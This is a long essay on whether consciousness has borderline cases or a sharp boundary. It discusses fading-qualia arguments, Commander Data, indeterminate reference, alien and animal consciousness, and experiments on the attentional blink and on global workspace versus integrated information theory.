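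Without a theory of consciousness, Schwitzgebel can't say where the borderline cases are. He thinks they might include some snails, fetuses at some stage, people falling asleep or going under an anaesthetic, and perhaps a person's perception of a refrigerator hum they aren't attending to. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, he adds artificial systems. An engineer could build a machine whose workspace sends information to only some of its subsystems. On a workspace theory, that machine might be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious.

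### More conscious and less conscious

This is a different question from whether consciousness comes in degrees. People sometimes say that a human is more conscious than a mouse, or that someone is less conscious when she is drowsy. Even if they are right, the mouse and the drowsy person may both be definitely conscious. Andrew Y. Lee, who also wrote the paper *Degrees of Consciousness*, made this point with the lamp's dimmer. Simon likewise accepts that experience can be more or less intense. He denies only that it can be more or less true that a creature is having an experience.

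A property can also have borderline cases even if all its clear cases have it equally. A human, a worm and a bacterium all seem to be equally alive, though there may be borderline cases of life. Cars, buses and bicycles are all equally vehicles, but a motor home without its wheels is a borderline case. Schwitzgebel uses these examples to answer an objection to his view that consciousness is vague. If it were, one might expect some of our own experiences to be nearer the border than others, as some bald men are nearer to having a full head of hair, and it isn't clear that any are. But cars, buses and bicycles don't differ in this way either, and "vehicle" is still vague. Perhaps all the experiences we can easily think of are clear cases, and the borderline ones are rare or happen mostly in other animals.

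During the operation, the woman's experience might gradually dim but remain definitely present until the last moment. Or it might stay vivid for as long as it was definitely present, and then become neither definitely present nor definitely absent. These possibilities are different, and one of David Chalmers's arguments depends on whether we distinguish them.

### Replacing the neurons

Chalmers imagines a different operation, which Mogensen (2025) describes in detail in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Dave is watching a loud and colourful basketball game. We replace his neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which does exactly what the old neuron did. The result is a machine called Robot, which has no biological brain but has the same fine-grained functional organization as Dave. At every stage the system talks and behaves just as Dave would.

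Suppose that Robot isn't conscious because silicon is the wrong material. Dave's experience must then have disappeared somewhere in the series. Chalmers thinks it can't have gone suddenly, because replacing one neuron would then switch off a vivid experience, and any such point would be arbitrary. So it must have faded. Where Dave sees bright red and yellow uniforms, Joe, who is halfway through the series, might see pale pink and murky brown, and where Dave hears the crowd roar, Joe might hear a distant rumble. But Joe works exactly as Dave does, so he insists that the colours are bright and the noise is deafening, and he can't notice that anything is wrong. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that a rational being with no malfunction could be so mistaken about its own experience. He concludes that nothing fades and Robot is conscious.

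This would show that the material doesn't matter as long as the fine-grained organization stays the same, but it wouldn't establish superficialism, the view that sharing our high-level organization is enough for consciousness. Geoffrey Lee's aliens share only the broad outline of how our minds work, so they could lack consciousness even if Chalmers is right about Robot.

Ned Block, whom Mogensen cites, thinks Joe is malfunctioning because his way of finding out about his own experiences is going badly wrong, even though every part of him does the same job as the corresponding part of Dave. Anyone who insists that Joe is healthy because he functions like Dave is assuming that nothing besides how he functions could count as a fault.

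Mogensen himself replies that Chalmers has left out borderline cases. At the start of the series, Dave definitely has his vivid experience of the game. Around the middle, it is indeterminate whether Joe has exactly that experience, but he definitely has no other. So Joe never definitely sees pale pink, and he has no dim experience to be wrong about. Later in the series, the system definitely has no experience at all.

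We will label the systems in the series X₁ to Xₙ, from Dave to Robot, and call Dave's experience E. On the supervaluationist theory, there is no particular number i for which "Xᵢ has E and Xᵢ₊₁ does not" is true, so it isn't true of any particular chip that it switches the experience off. We can also say that a sentence is more nearly true the more sharpenings make it true. "Xᵢ has E" then becomes slightly less true with each chip, even though nobody's experience gets dimmer.

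Mogensen gives a reason why a biological theorist might describe the series this way. Suppose E is a certain pattern of activity across the whole brain, just as water is H2O rather than any clear, drinkable liquid. As the chips go in, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of brain activity, because there is surely no exact proportion of living tissue that a thing must contain to count as a brain.

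This reply works only if each experience is a single brain-wide pattern. If separate patches of tissue produced the colours and the sounds, replacing the colour patch first might leave Joe definitely hearing the crowd but not definitely seeing any colours, while he went on describing red and yellow uniforms. In an earlier working paper, *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) calls the assumption of brain-wide patterns the reply's greatest weakness. He also acknowledges that many philosophers, including Chalmers, find it intuitive that borderline consciousness is impossible.

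But if there are no borderline cases of consciousness, the experience in Chalmers's fading option has to end abruptly, with one more chip taking the system from the faintest experience to none. This is the same problem as the luminous penny, and Chalmers himself says there is something odd about the idea that one extra element could make a system conscious.

Suppose Mogensen is right and Robot isn't conscious. Its internal states still do everything Dave's do, down to the smallest detail. A deflationary pluralist could say that nothing significant was lost as the chips went in, even if the word "conscious" stopped applying at some stage. Robot would be an obvious candidate for being quasi-conscious.

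### Sharp but arbitrary

Timothy Williamson defends epistemicism, the theory that every vague word has an exact boundary, though we can't find out where it is. On this view, there is a largest number of hairs a man can have and still be bald, and the way people use the word "bald" somehow fixes that number. Epistemicists therefore solve the puzzle about the woman by saying that one particular neuron makes the difference, and that we couldn't find out which one from any brain scan or argument.

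If they are right, the line between conscious beings and the rest is sharp, but so is the line between bald men and the rest, which nobody thinks is a deep division in nature. The sharp boundary may only reflect how we happen to use the word "conscious", so that a slightly different use would have put it at another neuron. For this reason, Geoffrey Lee thinks deflationary pluralism may be true even if consciousness has an exact boundary. He also thinks a reductive materialist should expect any exact boundary to be highly arbitrary, since consciousness presumably depends on several physical quantities that vary continuously. On his view, whether a question about consciousness is empty matters more than whether it has a definite answer.

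Schwitzgebel makes almost the same point in a footnote about workspaces. We could define a long list of properties, each requiring a slightly larger workspace than the one before, and insist that exactly one of them is consciousness. Unless something important happened at that exact size, we would have no reason to care more about that property than its neighbours. The lobster exclusionists illustrated the same point, since their word and ours stand for two such neighbouring properties.

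A dualist could still believe in a line that is both sharp and deep, because one more neuron might bring in the further ingredient that materialists deny. A line with borderline cases could also be deep. The woman might be a borderline case for a few thousand neurons in the middle of the operation, but her states before and after that stretch could still differ enormously.

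## Does the word "consciousness" pick out one physical property?

Suppose the only birds on an island are gulls, and the islanders call them "wicks". Everything they have ever called a wick is a gull, a seabird and a bird. Then a puffin and a sparrow arrive. If "wick" means gull, neither is a wick. If it means seabird, only the puffin is, and if it means bird, both are. The islanders can't settle which meaning is right by studying gulls more closely, because every gull fits all three.

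Materialists have reason to worry that "conscious" is like "wick". Balog gives a simple case in *Hard, Harder, Hardest*. Suppose that whenever a person has a certain experience, such as tasting a lemon, her brain is in a neural state N. Because of what N does in her, she is also in two functional states, a fairly specific one, F1, and a broader one, F2. Only humans have N, humans and fish have F1, and humans, fish and robots all have F2. If our word for the experience refers to N, only humans have the experience. If it refers to F1, fish have it too, and if it refers to F2, so do robots.

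Experiments on people may never separate these candidates. N fills both roles in humans, so anyone in N must also be in F1 and F2. Perhaps nothing else in a human brain could fill those roles. Balog allows that this is an empirical matter but finds it very plausible. The person tasting the lemon can't tell the candidates apart by thinking harder about the taste either. According to type-B materialists, she picks out the taste directly, by having it, not through a description of her neurons or of what the taste makes her do.

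Ned Block thinks there may be a fact of the matter that we have no idea how to discover, while David Papineau thinks there is none.

### Commander Data

*The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (Block 2002) adapts Commander Data, an android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Block's Data works like us in every respect covered by our common-sense understanding of the mind, so his pain-like states make him moan. He may differ from us in ways that only psychologists know about. For example, he need not follow the law that the louder a sound is, the more it has to change before people notice. His silicon chips have nothing relevant in common with our neurons.

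Block also excludes some discoveries that would bear on whether Data is conscious. If Data's pain-like state turned out to be of a kind that regulates the pituitary gland in humans and that nobody feels, we would have less reason to think he was in pain. So Block stipulates that Data has no states of this kind, and that no second creature inside him is controlling him.

The problem arises for people who think that consciousness is real and that we can't define it just by analysing what it does, and who also assume by default that it has a physical nature. Most type-B materialists accept all of this, and so does Block, who says that the problem threatens his own view.

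Anyone who met Data would reasonably take him to be conscious. But Block thinks that learning how Data works removes this ground for believing he is conscious without giving us a ground for believing he isn't, since we don't know that only neurons can produce consciousness. By a ground he means something strong enough to give us knowledge, though not certainty. He adds that we have no idea what a ground would look like in this case.

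Block argues that although Data behaves as we do, we can't infer that his behaviour has the same cause as ours. He describes two computers that carry out the same computations, one with electricity and the other with fluid in pipes. The fluid makes the hydraulic computer work, but we can't infer that there is any fluid in the electronic one.

More neuroscience might not settle which androids are conscious. Suppose scientists discovered that human experience consists in certain oscillations in the brain. If Data's chips oscillated in the same way, they could conclude that he was conscious. But another android could have the same high-level organization without the oscillations, and scientists still wouldn't know whether it was conscious. A theory that covered such androids would have to include some of them among its examples, and scientists couldn't do that without already knowing whether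 those androids were conscious.

If Data is conscious, a materialist could explain this in two ways. On the disjunctive view, illustrated earlier by jade, consciousness might be the property of having either the human realizer or Data's. On superficialism, consciousness is the high-level organization itself. Block thinks either view could be true, but that we have no idea what would justify believing either.

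Block's argument against the disjunctive view starts from how scientists come to believe that one thing is another. We accept that water is H2O, and that freezing is the formation of a lattice of molecules, because these identities explain things we couldn't otherwise explain. For example, ice floats because its lattice has an open structure, which makes it less dense than liquid water. Molten glass also hardens as it cools, but without forming a lattice. Chemists could have defined freezing as "either forming a lattice or hardening like glass", but this would have explained nothing more, so they treat the two as different processes. Block thinks we should be just as reluctant to combine our realizer with Data's.

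Block's objection to superficialism is also about explanation. Suppose psychologists found that being in pain makes sounds seem higher. If pain is just the role that common sense describes, we might be able to explain why people in pain say "ouch", but not why sounds seem higher to them. It would be odd to explain the familiar effects of pain one way and its newly discovered effects another way. Block admits this may not be conclusive, but he thinks superficialists have to show that their view explains enough to make up for it.

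This leaves the view that all conscious beings share some deep physical property. It is the only version of materialism that Block thinks we could have reason to accept, and it implies that Data isn't conscious. But nothing Block has said makes the other two versions less likely to be true. It would be unfair to Data to treat our inability to find out whether he is conscious as evidence that he isn't.

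Block gives a further reason to take seriously the possibility that Data is conscious. When asked whether red is closer to purple than blue is to yellow, Data answers as we do. Our answers depend on an elaborate structure of colour experiences. Data must have something inside him with a matching structure, so he resembles us in much more than saying "ouch" when pricked.

### Babies and rabbits

Brian McLaughlin replied at a conference in 2001 that Block had misunderstood why similar functioning is evidence of consciousness. In his view, it is evidence only because it suggests that another creature is physically like us. Once we learn what is inside Data, his functioning no longer suggests this, so we should conclude that he isn't conscious.

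McLaughlin pointed out that human babies function very differently from adults, yet we are sure they are conscious because we know they have the same kind of brain. We are fairly sure about rabbits for the same reason. But if an engineer built a robot that functioned just like a baby, few people would think it felt anything. We also believe that a paralysed patient with Alzheimer's disease still has sensations, even though the patient can do very little of what we can. In all these cases, physical similarity seems to count for more than functional similarity. According to Closer To Truth's *McLaughlin's Neurobiologicalism*, his own theory holds that consciousness depends on the physical material and not just on functional organization.

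Block answered that Data does share a physical property with us if the disjunctive view or superficialism is true, and that McLaughlin had given no reason to think either false. McLaughlin's examples show that shared biology can make us confident that a being is conscious even when it functions little like us. It doesn't follow that we should deny consciousness when the biology is different. A passport is strong evidence that someone is a citizen, but plenty of citizens don't have one. The robot baby suggests that functioning like a baby isn't enough for consciousness, but babies do so little that the example is weaker evidence about Data, who can discuss his colour experiences with the judge.

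### When several properties fit equally well

Block assumes that Data either is or isn't conscious, whether or not we can find out. In 2002, Papineau argued that this may be wrong. If materialism is true, he thought, "conscious" names some neural or functional property, but many such properties are present in us whenever we have experiences. Our use of the word fits many of them equally well, and they are about equally natural, so nothing makes the word name one rather than another. We are conscious on every candidate meaning and a stone is conscious on none, but Data is conscious on only some, and there is no further fact about which meaning is right.

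This differs from the indeterminacy in the case of the woman losing her neurons, where we could fix the kind of property and ask how much of it was enough. Papineau's problem would remain even if every candidate property had a sharp boundary, just as the islanders would still have a problem if every gull, seabird and bird were easy to identify.

Balog thinks Papineau is mistaken. In her view, when a woman looks at a red flower and thinks about how it looks to her, the experience is part of the thought and helps determine what the thought is about. This is a little like writing "red" in red ink and letting the ink's colour determine what the word means. There would then be no gap between the thought and the experience in which the reference could go wrong.

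This is an attractive account of how people think about their own experiences, but it isn't obvious how it helps with Papineau's problem. Scarlet ink is also red and coloured, so a sample of it doesn't tell us how wide a range of colours the word covers. Likewise, the woman's experience is an instance of N, F1 and F2. Balog says that how we use a concept in thinking also helps to fix what it refers to, so perhaps this use could favour one of the three. But it would have to do so without defining experience in physical or functional terms, because Balog agrees that our concepts of experience don't do that. Dualists don't have this difficulty, since they think there is a single non-physical property for the word to name.

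### How naturalness could decide

David Lewis proposed a rule that might help the islanders. A word refers to the property with the best balance of naturalness and fit with how people use the word. Before modern chemistry, people sometimes mistook iron pyrites, or fool's gold, for gold. If only usage mattered, "gold" might have meant "gold or shiny yellow pyrites". But the element is so much more natural than this mixed category that it is the better candidate, even though this means people were sometimes wrong about what was gold.

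To apply the rule to N, F1 and F2, suppose that people in this imaginary case are sure that humans are conscious, fairly confident that fish are, and fairly confident that robots aren't. F1 then fits their use best, since N leaves out fish and F2 includes robots. We will give each candidate marks out of ten for fit and for naturalness, then add its two marks together. Lewis gave no such formula, and the marks are made up, but they show how the rule works.

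| Candidate | Who has it | Fit with use | Naturalness if N stands out | Total | Naturalness if nothing stands out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | Humans | 7 | 10 | 17 | 6 | 13 |
| F1 | Humans and fish | 9 | 5 | 14 | 5 | 14 |
| F2 | Humans, fish and robots | 7 | 4 | 11 | 6 | 13 |

If N is much more natural than the other two, "conscious" means N. In that case fish are not conscious, and people were wrong to call them conscious, just as they were wrong to call fool's gold "gold". If none of the three is much more natural than the others, F1 is ahead by a single mark. Fit and naturalness are too inexact for such a small lead to decide what the word means, so its meaning may be indeterminate.

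Geoffrey Lee uses Lewis's rule to connect indeterminacy with pluralism. If one consciousness-like property in humans is far more natural than the rest, our word almost certainly refers to it. If several are about equally natural, as a pluralist about levels believes, Papineau could be right that the word's reference is indeterminate. Even then, if epistemicists are right, the word might have a definite meaning.

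The exotic rivals to consciousness don't cause this problem, because a property that no human has can't be what humans mean when they call themselves conscious, however natural that property is. So someone who thinks only that an alien could have something just as significant as consciousness can hold that the word "consciousness" definitely refers to one property, which the alien definitely lacks.

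Lewis's rule also counts against the disjunctive view. Lee thinks a word normally refers to a single natural kind unless the way people use it forces us to say otherwise, and he sees nothing in our use of "conscious" that forces us to include Data. This may be the kind of reason Block thought was missing. If Lee is right and superficialism is false, Data isn't conscious. But he may still be quasi-conscious, in which case the court has learned much less than it expected.

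Block could reply that this reasoning is backwards. He suggests that if we and Data have the same kind of experience, the experience itself shows that the disjunctive property marks a real similarity, even if the property looks untidy to a physicist. This is a top-down way of judging similarity, and someone who judges from the bottom up would reject it.

### What a baby shares with Data

Superficialists can treat consciousness as a single property without denying that Data has it. If only high-level organization matters, Data and humans are conscious for the same reason, even though Data has chips and humans have neurons. Superficialists can also say that Lee's aliens are conscious, so the aliens are not an example of unconscious beings with something just as significant as consciousness.

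Lee objects that the shared property may have to be extremely abstract. He uses McLaughlin's point that a human baby lacks the organization that common sense finds in adults and that Data copies. A baby has no plans for next week and can't reason about what other people believe. If the baby and Data both have a state as significant as adult consciousness, superficialists can count both as conscious only by finding some organization that the two share with each other, not just with an adult. Lee suspects that this organization might be so simple that a bumblebee or a smartphone has it too.

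Superficialists could accept that bees and smartphones are conscious, a view Lee calls radical superficialism. But if consciousness requires so little, we have a new reason to doubt that it is very significant. Lee thinks it more plausible that the baby resembles an adult in its kind of brain and Data resembles an adult in its way of reasoning. Each may then have something as significant as consciousness, even if only one of them is conscious.

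The bumblebee is the weaker of the two examples in this objection, since some researchers now think that certain insects are conscious. Lee also doesn't show that a baby and Data share only what a smartphone has too. Both turn towards things that interest them, learn from what happens and try to escape what damages them. A superficialist might be able to describe this organization in enough detail to exclude phones. But the description would have to be more than a list that happened to produce the verdicts we want, and by Lewis's rule the property it described would have to be about as natural as the neural property that the baby shares with us.

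Lee adds that something like pluralism would hold even if radical superficialism were true. An outside observer comparing humans with Lee's aliens would see a few abstract similarities and many differences. Even if we call the similarities "consciousness", the observer would have no reason to think them much more significant than the differences.

### Animals

Peter Carruthers applies a similar thought to real animals in *Human and Animal Minds* (2019). He accepts the global workspace theory, which explains human experience by the sharing of information around the brain. Other animals' brains share information too, but in different ways and to different extents. Carruthers argues that we each apply the concept of phenomenal consciousness to our own states from the inside, and that nothing in the concept determines how similar to ours an animal's mind must be for it to apply. He concludes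 that for many animals, there is no fact of the matter about whether they are conscious.

He also thinks this doesn't matter. On his view, consciousness isn't an extra ingredient that some animals have and others lack, so if scientists learned everything about how a fish perceives, remembers and makes decisions, they wouldn't be missing anything. We could still sympathize with a fish that was struggling to escape.

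Jonathan Birch replied to Carruthers in 2020. People ordinarily assume that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious, and that consciousness is never a matter of degree. Birch argued that Carruthers lets science overturn the first assumption while treating the second as fixed. He also argued that scientists might find a core mechanism for sharing information that humans definitely have in common with many other animals. In Lewis's terms, this mechanism might be natural enough for "conscious" to refer to it, and there would then be a fact about whether those animals are conscious.

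Birch's second point seems right, so Carruthers can't settle the question until scientists have compared the brains in detail. The results matter less to deflationary pluralists. If there turns out to be a fact about the fish, they can accept it and still ask whether it marks a significant boundary.

### A thousand alien species

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) argue, without first finding out what consciousness is, that it doesn't depend on our particular materials. They begin with a rule from cosmology, that we should not assume we have a privileged position in the universe unless we have evidence for it. They extend this rule to minds, arguing that we should not assume we are privileged in being conscious among all the species that pursue complicated goals, communicate and cooperate about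 as well as we do.

In 2026, Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, turned this into an argument with three premises:

1. The universe contains at least a thousand such species over its lifetime.
2. Some of them have substantially different physical substrates, the materials that realize their minds.
3. Some of these species with different substrates are conscious.

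It follows that consciousness is possible in substantially different materials. The first premise requires only one species per billion galaxies, while the median scientific estimate in one survey was more than one technological civilization per galaxy. The second premise relies on research into other possible chemistries. Life on Earth builds its large molecules from chains of carbon with elements such as oxygen and nitrogen attached. In sulphuric acid, like that in the clouds of Venus, silicon might perform some of the functions of the attached elements.

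The third premise depends on the Copernican rule. We would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2 per cent of these species were conscious, and less lucky if 20 per cent were, so Pober and Schwitzgebel suppose that at least 200 of the thousand are. If all 200 happened to have our chemistry, creatures with other chemistries would be unconscious without lacking any important ability, and our chemistry would be special for no reason that anyone can give.

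Pober and Schwitzgebel argue only that kinds of consciousness other than ours may not need neurons. They accept that a mind exactly like ours may need them, because a chip probably couldn't do everything a neuron does. Neurons respond to blood flow, to a gas that passes freely through cell membranes and to much else. Their argument doesn't rely on the thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces neurons with chips. They also reject Block's more recent claim that similarity to humans is the only sufficient reason to think something else is conscious.

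Their conclusion is modest. It would be true even if all conscious beings were carbon-based, as long as some had different chemical building blocks from others. It also leaves open whether computer chips could support consciousness. Pober thinks we should assume that current chips can't until we have a reason to think otherwise, while Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to exclude chips just because of their material if they can support sophisticated enough behaviour.

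Their 2024 paper also argues that a machine's behaviour is poor evidence of consciousness if its designers made it imitate human behaviour for an audience. This bears on Data, but Block doesn't say why Data's designer built him. If the designer wanted to impress people, we should discount Data's moans, though we would still have to explain the matching structure behind his judgements about colour.

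A deflationary pluralist could accept almost all of this but say that the aliens are quasi-conscious rather than conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober consider this reply in a footnote. Perhaps the aliens in one galaxy have "schmonsciousness" and those in another have "bronsciousness", different properties that give their lives just as much meaning and value. They say we could then apply the Copernican rule to the whole group of such properties, or to whatever they have in common.

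This would keep the rule, but the argument would then show only that something as significant as consciousness can occur in other materials, not that consciousness itself can. The third premise would also lose much of its support. Being one of the few conscious species seems suspiciously lucky if the others have nothing comparable. But if every species has an equally valuable property of its own, we need no more luck to have consciousness than a child in Budapest needs to be born in the country where most people speak Hungarian.

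Schwitzgebel and Pober also say that we shouldn't think ourselves special unless a neutral outsider could see evidence for it. Lee's unfeeling scientist is such an outsider, and Lee uses the scientist to question whether consciousness itself is special. Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude from modesty that aliens share our most important property, consciousness, but a pluralist could equally conclude from it that consciousness isn't the most important property.

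The pluralist still has to show that the aliens' states are as significant as ours, and their spacecraft and conversation alone don't establish this. But Pober and Schwitzgebel need our word "conscious" to cover those states, whatever chemistry they depend on, and the Copernican rule doesn't determine how widely the word applies. They could say that it names the whole group of properties, but that would be another disjunctive view. Or they could say that it names what the properties have in common, but then they would have to find something we share with the aliens that isn't so abstract that a smartphone has it too.

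## Have experiments found a break between conscious and unconscious states?

Geoffrey Lee doubts that any level at which we could describe a human brain stands out from the rest, but whether he is right depends partly on how brains work. If one brain process switched on abruptly whenever people reported an experience, and stayed off whenever they didn't, his unfeeling scientist would have a reason to draw a line there. Experimenters have looked for such a process for more than twenty years, mostly by presenting words, pictures and sounds that people barely notice.

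### Words that people miss

People looking for two targets in a rapid stream of items on a screen often miss the second if it comes a fraction of a second after the first. Psychologists call this the attentional blink. It is useful for studying consciousness because a person may see a word on one trial and miss it on the next, even when the display is the same.

In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, Sergent and Dehaene (2004) used the blink to test whether people ever half see a word. Participants rated how visible the target had been. The scale had 21 positions, with labels only at the ends ("not seen" and "maximal visibility"), according to the later review *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*. Participants could have used the middle for half-seen words, but their ratings clustered at the two ends. During the blink, they either identified the word as well as they did at other times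 or didn't detect it at all. Sergent and Dehaene took this to support models on which activity must reverberate in the brain before a person becomes conscious of anything. These models predict a sudden transition.

*Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* points out a complication in the same paper. When the experimenters hid words with a mask, an image that interferes with seeing the word, people did use the middle of the scale. In a separate experiment with masked numbers, the ratings were again mostly at the ends. So it was unclear from the start whether the sharp transition reflected consciousness in general or only certain ways of making words hard to see.

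### Ignition

A second experiment on the blink, published in 2005 and presented in Dehaene's lecture slides (2026), recorded people's brain activity. The early visual responses, about 96 and 180 milliseconds after the word appeared, were the same whether or not people saw it. The responses suddenly diverged at around 270 milliseconds, and in two later waves, at about 436 and 576 milliseconds, the difference was all-or-none. Supporters of global workspace theory call this sudden late amplification "ignition". They think it is the moment when information spreads from the sensory areas to the rest of the workspace and the person becomes conscious of the word.

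Average brain activity can't show that there is a switch. Suppose a faint sound produces an average activity of 5 on a made-up scale from 0 to 10. The activity might be close to 5 every time, or it might be close to 0 on half the trials and close to 10 on the rest. We can tell these apart only by looking at how much the activity varies from trial to trial.

Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) looked for such a break in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*. Twenty people listened to vowels in continuous noise while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, then said which vowel they had heard and how audible it was. When the vowel was on the edge of being audible, the ratings formed two clusters, one around zero and the other above the middle of the scale. For about the first 250 milliseconds, the recordings best fitted a model in which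 activity rises gradually with the strength of the sound. From then until about 700 milliseconds, a model with two separate states fitted better. The two-state model could also predict what people would report, without being trained on any reports. Given one trial on which a person heard a vowel and one on which she didn't, it would have correctly told them apart more than three-quarters of the time.

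This might only have been the activity involved in deciding what to report, since a report is a choice between options. So the participants also heard the vowels without having to respond to them, during a session of mental arithmetic and other unrelated tasks. When the researchers occasionally asked what was on their minds, participants said it was the sound 19 per cent of the time. The late activity still varied most at intermediate sound levels, as expected from a switch, and it helped to predict whether the sound was on someone's mind.

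This is the best evidence for a switch in the perception of a single stimulus. The main sample was small, but the researchers found similar activity in seven more people who only listened passively and in five who heard pure tones instead of vowels. However, one large late wave disappeared when people had no task to perform on the sounds. It belonged to the same family as the waves that were all-or-none in the 2005 recordings, so those waves may partly have reflected the task of reporting.

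### Weak glimpses

Other researchers suspected that the sharp transition came from the way people had to report what they saw. *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, by Overgaard, Rote and colleagues, responded to Sergent and Dehaene by comparing different methods of report. Morten Overgaard had already helped to develop the Perceptual Awareness Scale, and *Seeing without Seeing?* describes how it originated. In that earlier work, participants saw triangles, circles and squares for between 16 and 192 milliseconds and devised their own ratings of how clear each one was. All of them wanted more than two ratings, and they generally agreed on four: "not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image". A weak glimpse meant that they saw something but had no idea what it was. The more clearly people said they had seen a shape, the faster they identified it and the more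 often they were right, so the intermediate ratings weren't just noise.

*Seeing without Seeing?* then applied the scale to a patient with blindsight, who reported no visual experience in one quarter of her visual field. It interpreted her condition as degraded conscious vision rather than vision without consciousness. If that is right, some of philosophers' examples of unconscious perception may involve very poor conscious perception, which patients deny having when they can only choose between "seeing" and "not seeing".

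The scale has its own problems. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* shows that the description of an "almost clear" experience mentions both how vivid the stimulus was and how certain the observer felt about her answer. Someone could be certain about a dim shape or uncertain about a vivid one. Offering people four descriptions may also encourage them to use all four.

The attentional blink results didn't always replicate either. In *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink* (Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn, 2010), participants did give intermediate ratings, for both words and single characters.

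More recent studies try to avoid ratings. In a continuous reproduction task, a person might see a coloured target and then pick its colour from a wheel, so her answer can be slightly or completely wrong. If the blink dims experience, her answers should become less precise. If it removes experience altogether on some trials, her answers should be a mixture of precise ones and pure guesses. *The Attentional Blink Reveals the Probabilistic Nature of Discrete Conscious Perception* reports a mixture. Changing the delay between the two targets affected how likely people were to see the second one, but not how precisely they represented it when they did.

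*Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum* reaches the opposite conclusion, using data from 112 adults in four kinds of experiment, including the attentional blink and masking. It finds that a model placing every response on a single continuum easily accounts for the data, without assuming that awareness fails completely on some trials. *Two Faces of Perceptual Awareness During the Attentional Blink*, by Karabay, Wilhelm and colleagues, reports that awareness during the blink can be either gradual or discrete. The disagreement is now partly about which statistical model to use, and more data of the same kind may not settle it.

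### Colours and numbers

Windey, Gevers and Cleeremans (2013) offer a promising explanation for why the results conflict. They propose that whether experience is graded depends on how deeply the task makes people process what they see. They showed people coloured numbers and asked some questions about the colour, which takes little processing, and others about the number, which takes more. As the task got easier, people's awareness grew gradually for colours and more abruptly for numbers. In related work, Windey and Cleeremans showed stimuli for 10 to 80 milliseconds and found the same pattern in people's confidence ratings.

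This could explain why words in the blink seemed to appear all at once while simple shapes came into view gradually. To recognize a word, the brain has to combine its letters and match them to something in memory, and a partial match may be no use. Seeing a patch of red doesn't require a comparable process.

If Windey and colleagues are right, the abrupt change probably comes from what the brain is doing with the stimulus and isn't a general feature of conscious experience. Someone who thinks consciousness itself involves a switch could say that the colour and the number's meaning enter consciousness separately, each with its own timing. But they would still have to explain why seeing a colour, which is as good an example of conscious experience as any, doesn't show a clear break.

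The brain recordings raise a similar difficulty. *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures* cites evidence that the best predictor of how clearly someone sees a stimulus is a graded brain response, not the all-or-none wave that follows it. Perhaps experience begins with the graded response, and the wave determines what the person can do with the experience.

None of this shows that there are borderline cases of consciousness. When someone reports a brief glimpse of a shape, she may be less than fully conscious of it, or fully conscious of a very poor image of it. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* argues that no current method can tell these apart. A philosopher who believes that even the faintest experience is definitely an experience can accept every intermediate rating.

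### Two theories on trial

Researchers had mostly tested theories of consciousness separately, often with methods that favoured the theory they already believed. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Their group, the Cogitate Consortium, included supporters of both theories and neutral researchers. The group agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure, and only the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

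According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole. Its supporters think the network is probably at the back of the cortex. Workspace theorists give a special role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front.

The study had 256 participants. Of these, 120 lay in a brain scanner, 102 had the magnetic fields of their brains measured, and 34 were epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their skulls. They looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds. They only had to respond to a few rare targets, so the researchers could study how the brain responded to pictures that had nothing to do with the task.

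Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would ignite briefly when a picture appeared and again when it vanished, since the person's experience changes both times. Of the 655 electrodes over the relevant prefrontal areas, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses. The analysis found that pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. The prefrontal cortex also seemed to carry information about only part of what people saw. The researchers could tell from its activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object, but they found no trace of which face it was and hardly any of which way the face was turned.

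Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized for as long as a picture was visible. The researchers found only brief synchronization, and at lower frequencies than the theory required. The theory did better on another prediction. Some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture did, though information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second. The theory's supporters can point out that few electrodes were in the earliest visual areas. Workspace theory also got some support from a different measure of connectivity, which showed brief links to the prefrontal cortex at about the time the theory predicted, but the researchers had not planned to rely on that measure.

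Everyone saw every picture clearly, so the study didn't compare conscious with unconscious perception and can't show whether the change between them is abrupt. But it is evidence against the idea that prefrontal ignition occurs whenever experience changes. A workspace theorist might reply that people weren't attending to the blank screen after each picture. That may be true, but they presumably noticed that the picture had gone.

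The dispute has continued. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* says that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data, and argues that we can learn more from the result about the limits of the measurements than about the theories. In February 2026, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a plan for testing the same two theories in monkeys and mice. The Cogitate researchers had listed the lack of single-neuron recordings as a weakness of their own study, and they expected animal studies to help.

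### Patients and infants

The adults in these experiments were conscious the whole time. A participant who misses a word still sees the screen and feels her chair. So the experiments show how things enter the experience of someone already conscious, while the supposed deep line separates beings who have experience from those who have none. People who lose consciousness under an anaesthetic or after a brain injury, and infants who may be acquiring it, provide a closer test of that line.

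*Do we need a theory-based assessment of consciousness*, a paper about patients with brain injuries, argues that doctors are wrong to speak of levels of consciousness. On this view, a patient can be more or less awake and aware of more or fewer things, but she is always either aware or not. The paper's main evidence is that nobody has ever noticed themselves being less conscious in any other way. This is weak evidence, because we shouldn't expect anyone in a borderline state to be able to notice it and describe it afterwards.

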